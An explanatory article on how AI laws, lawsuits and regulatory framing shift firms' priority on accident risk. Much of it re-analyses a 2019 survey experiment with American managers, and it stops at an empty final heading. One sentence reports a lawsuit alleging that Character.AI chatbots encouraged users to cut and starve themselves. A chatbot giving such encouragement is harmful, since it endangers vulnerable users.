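# How regulation and legal pressure change the priority firms give to AI safety and accident risk

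## Legal pressure and the priority a firm gives to safety

A manager's company is about to release a product built on artificial intelligence (AI). Her team can test it for another month, which will probably reveal more faults, or the company can launch now, ahead of a competitor, and fix faults as customers report them. While she is deciding, the company's lawyer sends round a note about a new AI law. After reading it, she may give the extra month more weight, order a new policy document but launch on the original date, or forget the note by the following week.

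Legal pressure is any prospect of legal consequences for a firm, whether from statutes, agency rules, lawsuits, inspections or reporting duties. It is an open question how much this pressure changes the weight managers give to accidents, and whether the size of the penalty matters more than regulatory framing. Regulatory framing covers which harm a legal demand specifies, who enforces it, and whether it comes across to the firm as a duty, a cost, a liability or guidance.

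### Kinds of legal pressure

A general statute, such as the European Union's AI Act, applies across industries. The EU's AI Office began enforcing the Act against providers of general-purpose models (models that can perform many different tasks) on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawmakers postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Managers can therefore know about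 a rule for more than a year before anyone can enforce it against them.

Agencies that supervise a single sector write narrower and more technical rules. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, and carmakers certify that their own models meet them. Those standards assume a human driver. In autumn 2026 the agency proposed dropping the requirement for manual turn-signal controls in vehicles driven only by an automated system, as Land Line reported in *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* (2026).

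Courts can also put pressure on firms after someone has been harmed. Under product liability law, makers and sellers are legally responsible for injuries that their defective products cause. Kentucky's attorney general has sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, alleging that the chatbots are defective, according to The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* (2026). It is unsettled whether product liability applies to chatbots. In a separate set of Florida cases, OpenAI has argued that its chatbot ChatGPT is not a product, as Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

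A firm with a duty to report or disclose can choose its own safety measures but must describe them. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, imposes such a duty on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, which the analysis defines as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of learning of them, or within 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, penalties are up to $1 million per violation, and false or misleading statements count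 as violations.

Inspection and publicity put pressure on firms by exposing possible safety failures. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled its software in late 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. NHTSA later opened a public inquiry into whether the recall had worked, since most of the incidents came after the repair, as Engadget reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. News coverage of an inquiry links the company to the alleged failure, even though an inquiry is not a finding of fault.

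Firms face no penalty for ignoring voluntary guidance. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order under which AI companies may submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before public release, according to PPC Land (2026). That period is about as long as the month in the manager's dilemma. A longer one might have looked too burdensome for a fast-moving, competitive industry, according to Fortune (2026), and Trump had called off an earlier signing because he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China.

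A firm often faces several of these pressures at once. The AI Act combines fines with a duty to report serious incidents and gives the AI Office powers of inquiry. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began (Mätzler 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have also signed a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission's AI Act service desk describes as their means of meeting the statutory duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

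Officials who announce a rule also choose how to describe it. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, presented the turn-signal proposal as relief from "unnecessary regulatory burdens". When an EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called such images "a form of gender-based violence", according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Managers learn about a cost from Morrison's statement and about victims from Virkkunen's. But the ban also carries fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, so if firms respond to it, their response alone will not show whether the wording, the fine or both caused it.

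### Four kinds of evidence

A firm gives safety priority when it chooses safety over something else it wants, such as speed or revenue. This is hard to measure because outsiders rarely see those choices. It is also hard to tell whether a law changed a choice, since the manager in the example might have chosen the extra month without one. The chief executive and an engineer may rank safety differently, and the firm's budget may imply a third ranking. Researchers therefore rely on four kinds of evidence: what managers say, what they plan to spend, what they do, and how many accidents follow.

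Surveying managers is the cheapest way to measure the priority a firm gives to safety. The rating a manager gives an issue in a survey is called its stated importance. Managers' ratings can change within minutes of reading about a law, even one that no legislature has passed. But respondents can rate safety, privacy and speed all as very important, because the survey never makes them give up one for another. Some respondents also give the answer they think the researcher wants, which is known as a demand effect.

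When managers must divide a planned budget into shares that add up to 100 percent, a larger share for one item leaves less for the others. But the plan is not binding, and budget labels can obscure how money is used. Money for "strategy", for example, may pay for a hazard review or a marketing plan. A 2019 survey of American managers collected both ratings and budget plans. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* acknowledges that the survey's findings concern intent, not behavior.

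A firm's conduct comes closest to the ordinary meaning of priority, because a delayed launch, an extra round of tests or a recall shows that the firm gave something up. But outsiders mostly see the conduct that a law makes visible, such as published policies and filed reports, and a firm can produce those while it tests no more than before. Conduct is also weak evidence of results. Waymo installed its software update across the whole fleet, and NHTSA still had reason to ask whether the update had fixed the problem.

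Accident counts measure what safety laws aim to reduce, but they depend on more than the firm's priorities, including luck, how widely people use the product, and the reporting rules. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. In 2023 it added a five-day reporting obligation for less serious crashes and revised its definition of when a driving system counts as "engaged", as Walters and Watkins (2023) explain in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*. Such changes can alter the count even if the cars drive exactly as before. A firm that begins to take safety more seriously may even report more incidents because it looks harder for them.

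Incident counts are even weaker for the newest AI systems. In November 2026 Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission receives incident reports from AI companies but lacks an overall picture, according to *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) in the Portuguese news outlet ECO. She said the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The gravest accidents have not happened. The law firm Baker Botts noted in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the incident reports leading AI companies had recently disclosed showed no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. California's law is meant to prevent harm on that scale, but since none had occurred before the law either, its absence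 now cannot show whether the law works.

### How researchers look for causes

A firm that becomes more careful after a new law may be responding to the law, to the scandal that led to it, or to a large customer's complaint in the same month. The research methods below differ mainly in how well they separate these explanations.

In random assignment, researchers divide people or firms into groups by chance. They give each treatment group its own text or intervention and compare the results with those of a control group. Because chance alone determines the groups, a difference too large for chance to explain comes from the treatment. In a survey experiment, the treatments are different texts inside a questionnaire, which is the simplest way to test the effects of framing.

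A natural experiment uses an event that researchers didn't arrange, such as a law that takes effect in one state but not the next, to compare affected firms with unaffected ones. New York's law on frontier models starts in January 2027, a year after California's, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026). But the same few developers sell in both states, so there may be hardly any unaffected firms to compare.

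In a vignette study, respondents read about an imagined situation and say what they would think or do. Researchers often vary the details at random. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public imagined working at a technology company and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. Respondents who read that safeguards were in place gave answers about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who read that there were none. In a conjoint experiment, a related design, respondents compare whole packages side by side. Respondents in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared pairs of proposed AI rules that differed in purpose (safety or innovation), in who would regulate, and in whether they were national or international.

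Interviews let researchers ask people inside a firm how a decision was made, including who brought up the law and in which meeting. They can uncover reasons a questionnaire would not have listed. But interviewers usually reach only a few willing people, so interviews are weak evidence of how common a pattern is. Those people also rely on memory and have their own interests to protect.

### Four accounts of why law might change priorities

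Suppose the manager does choose the extra month of testing. One explanation is that the lawyer's note drew her attention to accidents. Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, argued that what decision-makers do depends on the issues they focus on, and that this focus depends on their situation and on how the firm's rules, resources and relationships distribute issues among them. Joseph and colleagues (2024), reviewing the research that followed, report that this school defines a firm's strategy as its pattern of attention. On this account, a law makes accidents more salient, so they come to a decision-maker's mind more readily. A reminder with no penalty attached could do the same, and the effect might fade once other business takes up her attention.

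Another account is deterrence, in which firms comply because of the expected cost of being caught and punished. That cost is the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. If a developer puts the chance of a $1 million penalty at 2 percent, the expected cost is $20,000, which could easily be less than the cost of a month's delay. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the AI Act's 3 percent ceiling is €300 million, and the same 2 percent chance gives an expected cost of €6 million. The probability depends on the enforcer's capacity as well as its powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

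On the third account, the manager takes the law as a signal of her company's duty to the people who will use the product, and she tests for longer because that now seems the right thing to do. She should then do so even where nobody is likely to check. But this response may be fragile, since a small fine could change her decision frame, leading her to see the choice as a business one rather than an ethical one.

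The last account is that the law produces only the appearance of compliance. Sociologists of law use the term "symbolic compliance" for policies, offices and documents that signal obedience without necessarily changing the conduct the law targets. SB 53 relies heavily on documents that the companies write themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as trusting frontier companies to design and disclose their own risk management while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. Where verification is weak, a company could publish a careful framework without delaying its launch. The evidence of such a response would be more paperwork and more safety staff on the organization chart, but no more testing than before.

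## An experiment with 1,245 American managers

In August 2019 four researchers asked managers in the United States how they planned to use AI and how much its possible harms mattered to them. Before answering, most of the managers read a paragraph about a law or a regulator, which the researchers assigned at random. The researchers were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court, Benjamin Larsen of Copenhagen Business School, and Yong Suk Lee and Michael Webb of Stanford University. As far as they knew, nobody had yet studied how regulation might affect firms' adoption of AI.

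*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) reported that managers who read about regulation rated safety, privacy, bias and transparency as more important, and were less inclined to adopt AI. It appeared in the Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization, online in April 2022 and in print in March 2024. The detailed numbers below come from an earlier version, the September 2019 working paper *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019). The published estimates are probably close to these, because the working paper's November 2019 revision kept the same coefficients, and *AI Ethics, Regulation & Firm Implications* (Larsen and Lee, 2022) repeated its main figure for adoption shortly before the journal article came out.

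Later experiments with managers focused on other outcomes. *Managing the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2025) measured which social and regulatory policies Danish managers favored. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (2025), Merritt, Dominski and colleagues asked 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain about AI adoption to see whether middle managers delay it.

### Who took part

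Lee and colleagues recruited through SurveyMonkey Audience, an online panel service that lets researchers target specific groups. They sought owners, partners, top executives, and senior and middle managers at firms with at least 50 employees, because they were likely to know what technology their firm used and to have a say in adopting it. The firms came from three broad industries: healthcare (with pharmaceuticals and biotechnology), automotive (with transportation and distribution), and retail and wholesale.

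The survey drew 2,610 responses. The researchers excluded people who were not managers (about 21 percent), people at firms with fewer than 50 employees (about 34 percent), people who admitted they had not given the questions their full attention (about 10 percent), and the fastest 1 percent of respondents. Some people fell into more than one of these groups. The remaining 1,245 managers took 7.3 minutes on average to finish.

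In the final sample, 42.5 percent of the managers worked in healthcare, 38.9 percent in retail and wholesale, and 18.6 percent, or about 230 people, in automotive. Two-thirds were women and about a third were under 30. Roughly half worked at firms with annual revenue below $10 million. About three-quarters said that their workplace already used machine learning, and nearly as many said the same of computer vision and of software that processes language. Those figures are high for 2019, so either the managers came from unusually advanced firms or many of them applied the terms loosely.

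### What the managers read

The control group and the four treatment groups each had between 239 and 267 managers, about a fifth of the sample. Everyone read the same first paragraph, which said that early adopters of AI had begun to profit from it and that 47 percent of companies had built at least one AI capability into their business. The second paragraph differed by group.

Managers in the control group read a paragraph saying that most organizations were still far from getting the full value out of AI. It said executives would need to consider transparency, biased data, "concerns about safety and privacy", and how AI fitted their strategy. It did not mention law. Because the control paragraph mentioned safety, the experiment measures the effect of legal news beyond that of a simple reminder about safety.

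In the Accountability Act arm, managers read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in April 2019. They learned that firms using or selling AI would have to disclose how they had developed and trained their systems and what data they used. Firms would also have to tell a government agency how the systems affected safety, accuracy, fairness, bias, discrimination and privacy. They also read that the rules should take effect in 2020, but the bill stalled, as Larsen and Lee noted, and its sponsors introduced a new version in 2022.

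Managers in the agency arm read about the regulator of their own industry, so this arm had three different texts:

- Healthcare managers read that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned to examine and approve AI products before sale and to approve later changes to the algorithms. The agency would assess how well a firm managed risks such as unexplained diagnoses and the exposure of patients' data.
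- Automotive managers read that NHTSA regarded its own safety standards as an unintended barrier to self-driving vehicles and preferred voluntary guidance to rules that could stifle innovation. The existing standards would stay in force until the agency had revised them.
- Retail managers read that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, had held hearings on unfair and deceptive practices. Retailers would probably have to assess and disclose how their AI affected discrimination, transparency and the security of customers' data.

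In the existing-law arm, managers read that firms using AI were already subject to general law. Tort law, which lets people sue over harm that others cause them, may require a company to avoid negligent uses of AI that could hurt the public. Employment, labor and civil rights law could make a company liable for hiring or firing decisions made with the help of AI.

Managers in the privacy arm read about the California Consumer Privacy Act, which was due to take effect in January 2020. They read that businesses trading in Californians' personal information would have to disclose how they used and stored it, and that other states would probably follow. The paragraph they read did not mention accidents or physical harm.

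### The questions and the safety ratings

All groups then answered the same questions about AI adoption, budgets, innovation, ethical issues and staffing. For the ethical issues, managers rated the importance of five matters:

- layoffs or other labor problems caused by AI
- racial and gender bias in algorithms
- safety and accidents related to AI
- privacy and data security
- whether people can see and explain how an algorithm reaches its results

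The possible answers were "not important", "slightly important", "moderately important", "important" and "very important", which the researchers coded from 1 to 5.

The researchers compared each arm with the control group using an ordered probit. The model controlled for the manager's state, industry, role, age, sex, race and education, the largest budget the manager had handled, and the firm's size, revenue, management practices and current use of AI. Random assignment had left the groups similar on nearly all of these, though the Accountability Act arm had more Black and fewer white respondents than the control group.

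The table gives the estimated effect of each text in standard deviations of the underlying attitude, with standard errors in parentheses. A standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. Researchers usually treat an effect as distinguishable from zero if the estimate is at least about twice its standard error. The average ratings are for the whole sample, including the control group.

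| Issue | Average rating (1 to 5) | Accountability Act | Agency | Existing law | Privacy act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and accidents | 3.74 | 0.237 (0.088) | 0.300 (0.096) | 0.248 (0.102) | 0.194 (0.096) |
| Privacy and data security | 3.93 | 0.006 (0.083) | 0.090 (0.103) | 0.217 (0.087) | 0.229 (0.109) |
| Transparency and explainability | 3.65 | 0.043 (0.084) | 0.215 (0.098) | 0.157 (0.095) | 0.157 (0.104) |
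| Bias and discrimination | 3.46 | 0.041 (0.085) | 0.154 (0.091) | 0.011 (0.106) | 0.131 (0.105) |
| Layoffs and labor issues | 3.44 | 0.070 (0.087) | 0.038 (0.094) | 0.084 (0.111) | 0.146 (0.101) |

Safety is the only issue on which all four texts had an effect distinguishable from zero. The evidence is weakest for the privacy act, where the 95 percent confidence interval runs from just above zero to 0.38. Safety already had the second-highest average rating of the five issues, so managers had not been neglecting it.

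Concern about the other issues depended more on which text managers read. Concern about privacy rose among those who read about existing law or the privacy act, but hardly at all among those who read about the Accountability Act, even though that text listed privacy among the effects firms would have to disclose. Concern about transparency rose clearly in the agency arm. For bias, only the agency arm's estimate came near the usual threshold for statistical significance, and for layoffs none did. All twenty estimates are positive, however, so concern may have risen slightly in general, by too little for an experiment of this size to detect issue by issue.

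### From a coefficient to a share of managers

A shift of 0.30 standard deviations is easier to interpret when converted into a share of managers. An ordered probit assumes that managers' attitudes to accidents lie on a continuous scale and follow a bell curve. Four cut points divide the scale into the five possible answers, and managers above the highest cut point answer "very important". In the model, reading about a law moves every manager up the scale by the same amount, the coefficient, and the cut points stay fixed.

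Suppose that 28 percent of the control group answered "very important". This share is an assumption, because the working paper gives no breakdown of the control group's answers. On a standard bell curve, 28 percent of cases lie above a point 0.583 standard deviations over the mean, so that is where the highest cut point must be. The agency texts raise every attitude by 0.300, which leaves the average manager only 0.283 below the cut point. With Φ standing for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, the calculation is:

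- control group: 1 − Φ(0.583) = 0.28
- agency arm: 1 − Φ(0.583 − 0.300) = 1 − Φ(0.283) = 0.39

The share of managers who answer "very important" therefore rises from 28 to about 39 percent. From the same starting point, it would reach about 37 percent in the existing-law arm, between 36 and 37 percent in the Accountability Act arm and 35 percent in the privacy arm.

These shares are as uncertain as the estimates behind them. The 95 percent interval around the coefficient of 0.300 runs from 0.11 to 0.49, which corresponds to a final share between 32 and 46 percent. The final share also depends on how many managers in the control group chose the top answer. If only 10 percent had chosen it, the same coefficient would have raised the share to 16 percent, and if half had chosen it, to 62 percent.

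Fewer managers also end up at the lower end of the scale. If 15 percent of the control group had answered "not important" or "slightly important", a shift of 0.30 would have cut that share to about 9 percent. Most managers would still give the same answer, because their attitude would not move far enough to change it. All these figures treat managers as alike on the characteristics the researchers controlled for. The changes would be slightly smaller across a varied sample.

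### Plans to use AI

Managers also said how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the following year, from none to ten or more. The average was 3.4. Those who read about the Accountability Act planned 0.55 fewer than the control group, a reduction of about 16 percent. The reduction was about 18 percent in the existing-law arm and 13 percent in the privacy arm, although the privacy estimate is distinguishable from zero only when the model includes all the control variables. The reduction of about 11 percent in the agency arm could be due to chance.

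Using AI in fewer places leaves fewer opportunities for it to cause an accident, so some managers may have cut back for safety. Others may have wanted to avoid paperwork or lawsuits, or to wait until the rules were clearer. The researchers did not ask managers for their reasons. They emphasized uncertainty as an explanation, and took the strong response to existing law as a sign that managers do not usually have those laws in mind.

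Brookings's summary of the published article describes the result as a trade-off between concern about ethical issues and willingness to adopt AI. On average, concern did rise and willingness to adopt did fall. But the working paper analyzes the two answers separately, so it does not show whether the managers who became more worried about accidents were also the ones who scaled back their plans.

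### Budgets and staff

Managers next divided a hypothetical AI budget among six items. On average they gave 22 percent to research and development, 19 percent to hiring people to run AI systems, 16 percent to training current employees, 15 percent to buying AI packages from vendors, 15 percent to developing AI strategy and 13 percent to computing and data.

The share for strategy rose by 3.0 percentage points in the Accountability Act arm, 2.7 in the existing-law arm and 2.2 in the agency arm. It barely changed in the privacy arm. Only the Accountability Act increase is statistically significant at the conventional level. The existing-law and agency increases meet a looser threshold, which gives a false positive 10% of the time when there is no real effect.

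For a firm with an AI budget of $100,000, the estimates for the Accountability Act imply the following changes:

| Item | Change |
|---|---|
| Developing AI strategy | +$2,966 |
| Hiring people to run AI systems | +$2,237 |
| Research and development | +$102 |
| Computing and data | −$1,208 |
| Buying AI packages | −$1,749 |
| Training current employees | −$2,349 |

The estimated shares for training and purchases fell in all four arms, but none of these reductions passes the usual test on its own.

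It is hard to say whether any of this money would have gone to preventing accidents. None of the survey's six items was for safety testing, and the strategy item was defined as developing an AI strategy compatible with the company's overall business strategy. In the abstract of the published article, Cuéllar and colleagues describe that item as strategy "including ethical issues", which goes further than the survey's wording supports. A cut in training might even make accidents more likely, if employees who understand a system less well are slower to notice its faults.

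The total AI budget did not change reliably. Some managers seem to have answered in thousands of dollars when the question asked for dollars, so the researchers repeated the analysis with the 813 people who had entered at least $10,000. In this group, managers in the agency arm planned to spend more than the control group. The researchers put the difference at about 38 percent, but the statistical support for it was borderline.

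Managers in the existing-law and privacy arms were also more inclined to increase the number of managers at their firm. Lee and colleagues took this and the strategy money to mean that regulation makes firms "think". In their September abstract, they add that this reduces hiring of technical or lower-skilled workers, but none of the estimates for those workers is distinguishable from zero, and the Brookings summary reports no effect on any occupation other than managers. No arm changed plans for joint research, patents or new products in the sample as a whole.

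Respondents' views on who is responsible for AI also bear on the idea that a law reminds managers of a duty. When asked who was primarily responsible for ethical issues with AI in their business, 38.6 percent chose managers, 20.9 percent the vendors of AI packages, 17.2 percent engineers, 16.9 percent the government and 3.9 percent the courts. Reading about regulation led respondents to rate accidents as more important, but it did not make them measurably more likely to choose managers as the responsible party. The only clear change in their answers about responsibility was in the agency arm, where more respondents chose the courts.

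### Differences between industries and firms

The researchers also estimated the effects separately for each industry and for small and large firms, divided at $10 million in annual revenue. The next table shows the results for safety and accidents, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Group | Accountability Act | Agency | Existing law | Privacy act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.326 (0.115) | 0.307 (0.111) | 0.158 (0.156) | 0.188 (0.138) |
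| Automotive | 0.343 (0.255) | 0.568 (0.221) | 0.450 (0.252) | 0.195 (0.222) |
| Retail and wholesale | 0.076 (0.165) | 0.141 (0.187) | 0.224 (0.155) | 0.178 (0.170) |
| Small firms | 0.226 (0.126) | 0.385 (0.123) | 0.233 (0.155) | 0.273 (0.127) |
| Large firms | 0.255 (0.150) | 0.214 (0.134) | 0.260 (0.151) | 0.118 (0.144) |

In healthcare, managers responded clearly to the Accountability Act and to the FDA's plans. The largest estimated effect was among automotive managers who had read that NHTSA wanted to remove barriers to innovation, but that group had fewer than about 50 people. If 28 percent of comparable managers in the control group had answered "very important", the share after reading the NHTSA paragraph could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. In retail, no text had a detectable effect on safety ratings.

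Retail managers showed the clearest drop in plans to adopt AI, roughly a quarter in every arm, but no detectable rise in concern about accidents. Automotive managers became more concerned, at least after the NHTSA paragraph, but did not cut their plans in any arm; the estimates are slightly positive. In healthcare, the Accountability Act seems to have both raised concern and reduced planned adoption, although the evidence for the reduction is weaker. The retail and automotive results make it less likely that concern about accidents was the main reason managers planned to adopt less AI. The subgroups are small, though, and the differences between them could partly be noise.

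Brookings nevertheless reports a trade-off between ethical concern and adoption in both healthcare and retail. The concern that rose in retail was about transparency, among managers who had read about the FTC. Those who had read about the Accountability Act rated privacy lower than the control group did. Lee and colleagues suggested in September that this might be an anomaly, or that retailers worry less about privacy when they expect a clear set of rules to replace uncertain ones.

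Automotive managers also moved the most money to strategy, raising its share of the budget by 6.7 to 7.7 percentage points depending on the arm. The researchers linked this to fierce competition in self-driving technology, where a rule change can alter a firm's prospects. That explanation fits spending on planning for market position at least as well as spending on safety.

Managers of small firms in every arm planned to adopt AI in about a fifth fewer processes. The reductions among large firms were smaller and could all be due to chance. The researchers reasoned that large firms can absorb the cost of regulation more easily. Under the Accountability Act, managers of small firms gave 5.8 percentage points more of the budget to strategy and 4.6 points less to training, while managers of large firms gave 5.4 points more to hiring people to run AI systems.

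As introduced, the bill applied only to firms with at least $50 million in annual receipts or with personal information on more than a million consumers. The managers read nothing about these limits. Most of the small firms would probably have been exempt, so their managers were responding to a burden they would not have faced. The table shows no consistent gap in safety ratings between small and large firms.

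### Why safety, according to the researchers

The 2019 working paper reports that every text affected managers' answers about safety, but it does not explain why. In the Brookings summary, written after the article was published, Cuéllar and his coauthors suggested that this was because safety is concrete and measurable. If an AI system causes harm, a manager can identify the incident and judge whether things are getting better or worse. Bias and transparency are harder to assess, and managers may struggle to see what a broad solution would look like. They added that responses could also depend on how far managers expect a regulator to enforce the rules.

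The explanation is plausible for the contrast between accidents and transparency, because a car crash is easier to recognize than an insufficiently explained algorithm. It also fits the idea that a legal message works by bringing an issue to mind, since a manager who reads about regulation in general terms may find an accident the easiest consequence to imagine.

But the experiment did not test this explanation. The researchers did not vary how concretely the texts described a harm or ask managers how measurable they found each issue. The explanation also fits poorly with the result for layoffs. A firm can count dismissed employees at least as easily as accidents, and managers in the existing-law arm had just read about liability for decisions to dismiss people, yet their concern about layoffs did not rise detectably.

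## What in the legal messages moved the managers' answers

Comparing the paragraphs the managers read may also help explain their answers. If the kind of law mattered, safety ratings should have differed from one text to another, whereas if any mention of law was enough, they should have risen by about the same amount with each text.

### Comparing the texts

The table shows the wording of each text and its effect on the safety rating, in standard deviations, with standard errors in parentheses. The effects for the FDA, NHTSA and FTC texts are based only on managers in the relevant industry.

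| Text | Wording on safety | Demand on the firm | Effect on safety rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | "safety" once | None | Baseline |
| Accountability Act | "safety" once | Disclose how its AI works and what effects it has | 0.237 (0.088) |
| FDA (healthcare) | None, but mentions "risks" | Obtain approval before sale and for later changes | 0.307 (0.111) |
| NHTSA (automotive) | "safety" three times | Nothing new; existing standards stay | 0.568 (0.221) |
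| FTC (retail) | None | Probably assess and disclose effects | 0.141 (0.187) |
| Existing law | "harm to the public" | Avoid negligence, or risk liability | 0.248 (0.102) |
| Privacy act | None | Disclose how it uses personal data | 0.194 (0.096) |

Whether a text contained the word "safety" seems to have made little difference to managers' ratings. In the cleanest comparison, healthcare managers' ratings rose by 0.326 after the Accountability Act text, which lists safety among the effects a firm must disclose, and by 0.307 after the FDA text, which does not contain the word.

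The privacy text discusses only personal data, but managers who read it still rated safety higher than the control group did, even though the control group had just seen the word "safety". Their ratings of all five issues rose by similar amounts, between 0.13 and 0.23. Safety rose only 0.03 more than the average of the other four, compared with 0.20 more in the Accountability Act arm. The privacy text may therefore have made managers more concerned about AI in general, while the Accountability Act text may have made them more concerned about accidents in particular.

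Managers in the existing-law arm read only about existing law, so their firms' legal position had not changed, but their safety ratings still rose by about as much as in the other arms. None of the texts gave the size of a fine or the chance of being caught, so managers could not calculate an expected cost. Both facts fit the attention account better than deterrence. Lee and colleagues moved toward that explanation in their November 2019 revision, which described making the prospect of regulation "more salient". But some managers may have learned for the first time that negligence law covers AI, and so raised their estimate of the legal risk. The survey did not ask what they knew beforehand.

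It is also possible that something other than law changed the managers' answers. The legal paragraphs were all longer than 100 words, while the control paragraph was about 70 words and mostly about getting value out of AI. The privacy paragraph also included a non-legal claim, that the public was increasingly worried about data privacy. The 2019 experiment did not include a paragraph about a serious AI accident with no mention of law, or one about an unrelated law, such as a new accounting rule. Either might have raised the ratings just as much.

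### The NHTSA text

The largest effect came from a text in which the regulator favored voluntary guidance and fewer barriers to innovation. This suggests that managers did not worry about accidents only when they expected stricter rules, since otherwise this text should have had the smallest effect.

The message's wording may explain the managers' answers. "Safety" appears once in the agency's name and twice in references to its standards, and the paragraph opens with companies using cities as testing grounds for unmanned vehicles, which easily brings a crash to mind. Managers who read that the regulator is stepping back may also conclude that preventing accidents is now up to the company. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

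The NHTSA effect may also be mostly chance. Only about 50 automotive managers read the text, and their estimate of 0.568 is the highest of twelve industry estimates for safety. The highest of many imprecise estimates usually overstates the true effect. The automotive estimate for existing law was also high, at 0.450, so the industry's small control group may have been unusually relaxed about accidents. The NHTSA effect exceeds the FDA effect by 0.26, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.25.

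### Whether the arms differed from one another

Across the whole sample, the agency arm had the largest effect on safety, 0.300, and the privacy arm the smallest, 0.194. The gap is 0.106. If the two estimates came from separate experiments, the standard error of the gap would be:

√(0.096² + 0.096²) = 0.136

But the researchers compared both arms with the same control group. Any chance error in that group's ratings shifts both estimates equally and drops out of the gap. Since the groups were of similar size, the control group accounts for about half of each squared standard error. Without it, the calculation becomes:

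√(½ × 0.096² + ½ × 0.096²) = 0.096

The gap is then 1.1 standard errors, well short of the two that researchers usually require. Its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.29, so the agency texts may have been much more effective than the privacy text or slightly less effective.

The four estimates are unusually close together. If all four texts had the same true effect, chance would typically scatter the estimates with a standard deviation of about 0.07, but theirs is about 0.04. The laws may still have differed in effectiveness, because the experiment could detect only large differences. Two estimates would have had to differ by about 0.19 to pass the usual significance test, which is as large as the whole effect of the privacy text.

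The same problem affects one of the main claims about adoption. Lee and colleagues say in the abstract of their working paper that regulation by a specific agency affects adoption less than general regulation does. Managers planned 0.55 fewer processes in the Accountability Act arm and 0.39 fewer in the agency arm, a difference of 0.17 with a standard error of about 0.25. Only the first reduction is statistically significant, but that is not evidence that the two differ. In their Brookings summary, the researchers advise policymakers to tailor AI rules to particular industries. There may be good reasons to do so, but the experiment does not show that managers respond differently to an agency than to a general statute.

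### Twenty tests

The researchers ran twenty tests on the ethical ratings, one for each combination of four arms and five issues. If there were no real effects, about one of the twenty would be significant by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold. Seven were significant: all four for safety, two for privacy and one for transparency.

A Bonferroni correction guards against chance findings by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the text had no effect. For safety, the p-values are approximately:

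- agency: 0.002
- Accountability Act: 0.007
- existing law: 0.015
- privacy act: 0.044

Only the agency result survives, and none of the results for the other four issues does.

This correction keeps the chance of even one false positive among the twenty tests below 5 percent. An estimate must be about three standard errors from zero to pass, so the correction misses more real effects. It is stricter than necessary when tests overlap, as they do here, because the same people rated all five issues and every arm shared one control group. If the researchers had announced beforehand that safety was their main outcome, they would have needed to correct for only four tests, and the Accountability Act result would also have passed. The working paper mentions no such plan.

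A simpler test is whether reading any of the legal texts raised the safety rating. The four effects average 0.245, with a standard error of about 0.076 if the control group's error is counted once. The p-value is about 0.001, which passes even the threshold for twenty tests. The four positive results are not independent, since an unusual control group would have raised them all, but this standard error allows for that. The evidence that legal messages as a whole raised concern about accidents is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular law did.

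It is less clear that the messages changed managers' ratings of safety more than their ratings of other issues. The same average is about 0.14 for both transparency and privacy, and 0.08 for bias and layoffs. None of these is statistically significant by the usual test, but safety's lead over transparency is only 0.10. Whether that lead could be due to chance depends on how strongly managers' ratings of the two issues were correlated, which the working paper does not report. At a correlation of 0.5, the lead would be less than 1.5 standard errors. There may therefore be no real difference to explain by suggesting that managers responded to safety because it is concrete.

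### Ratings and priorities

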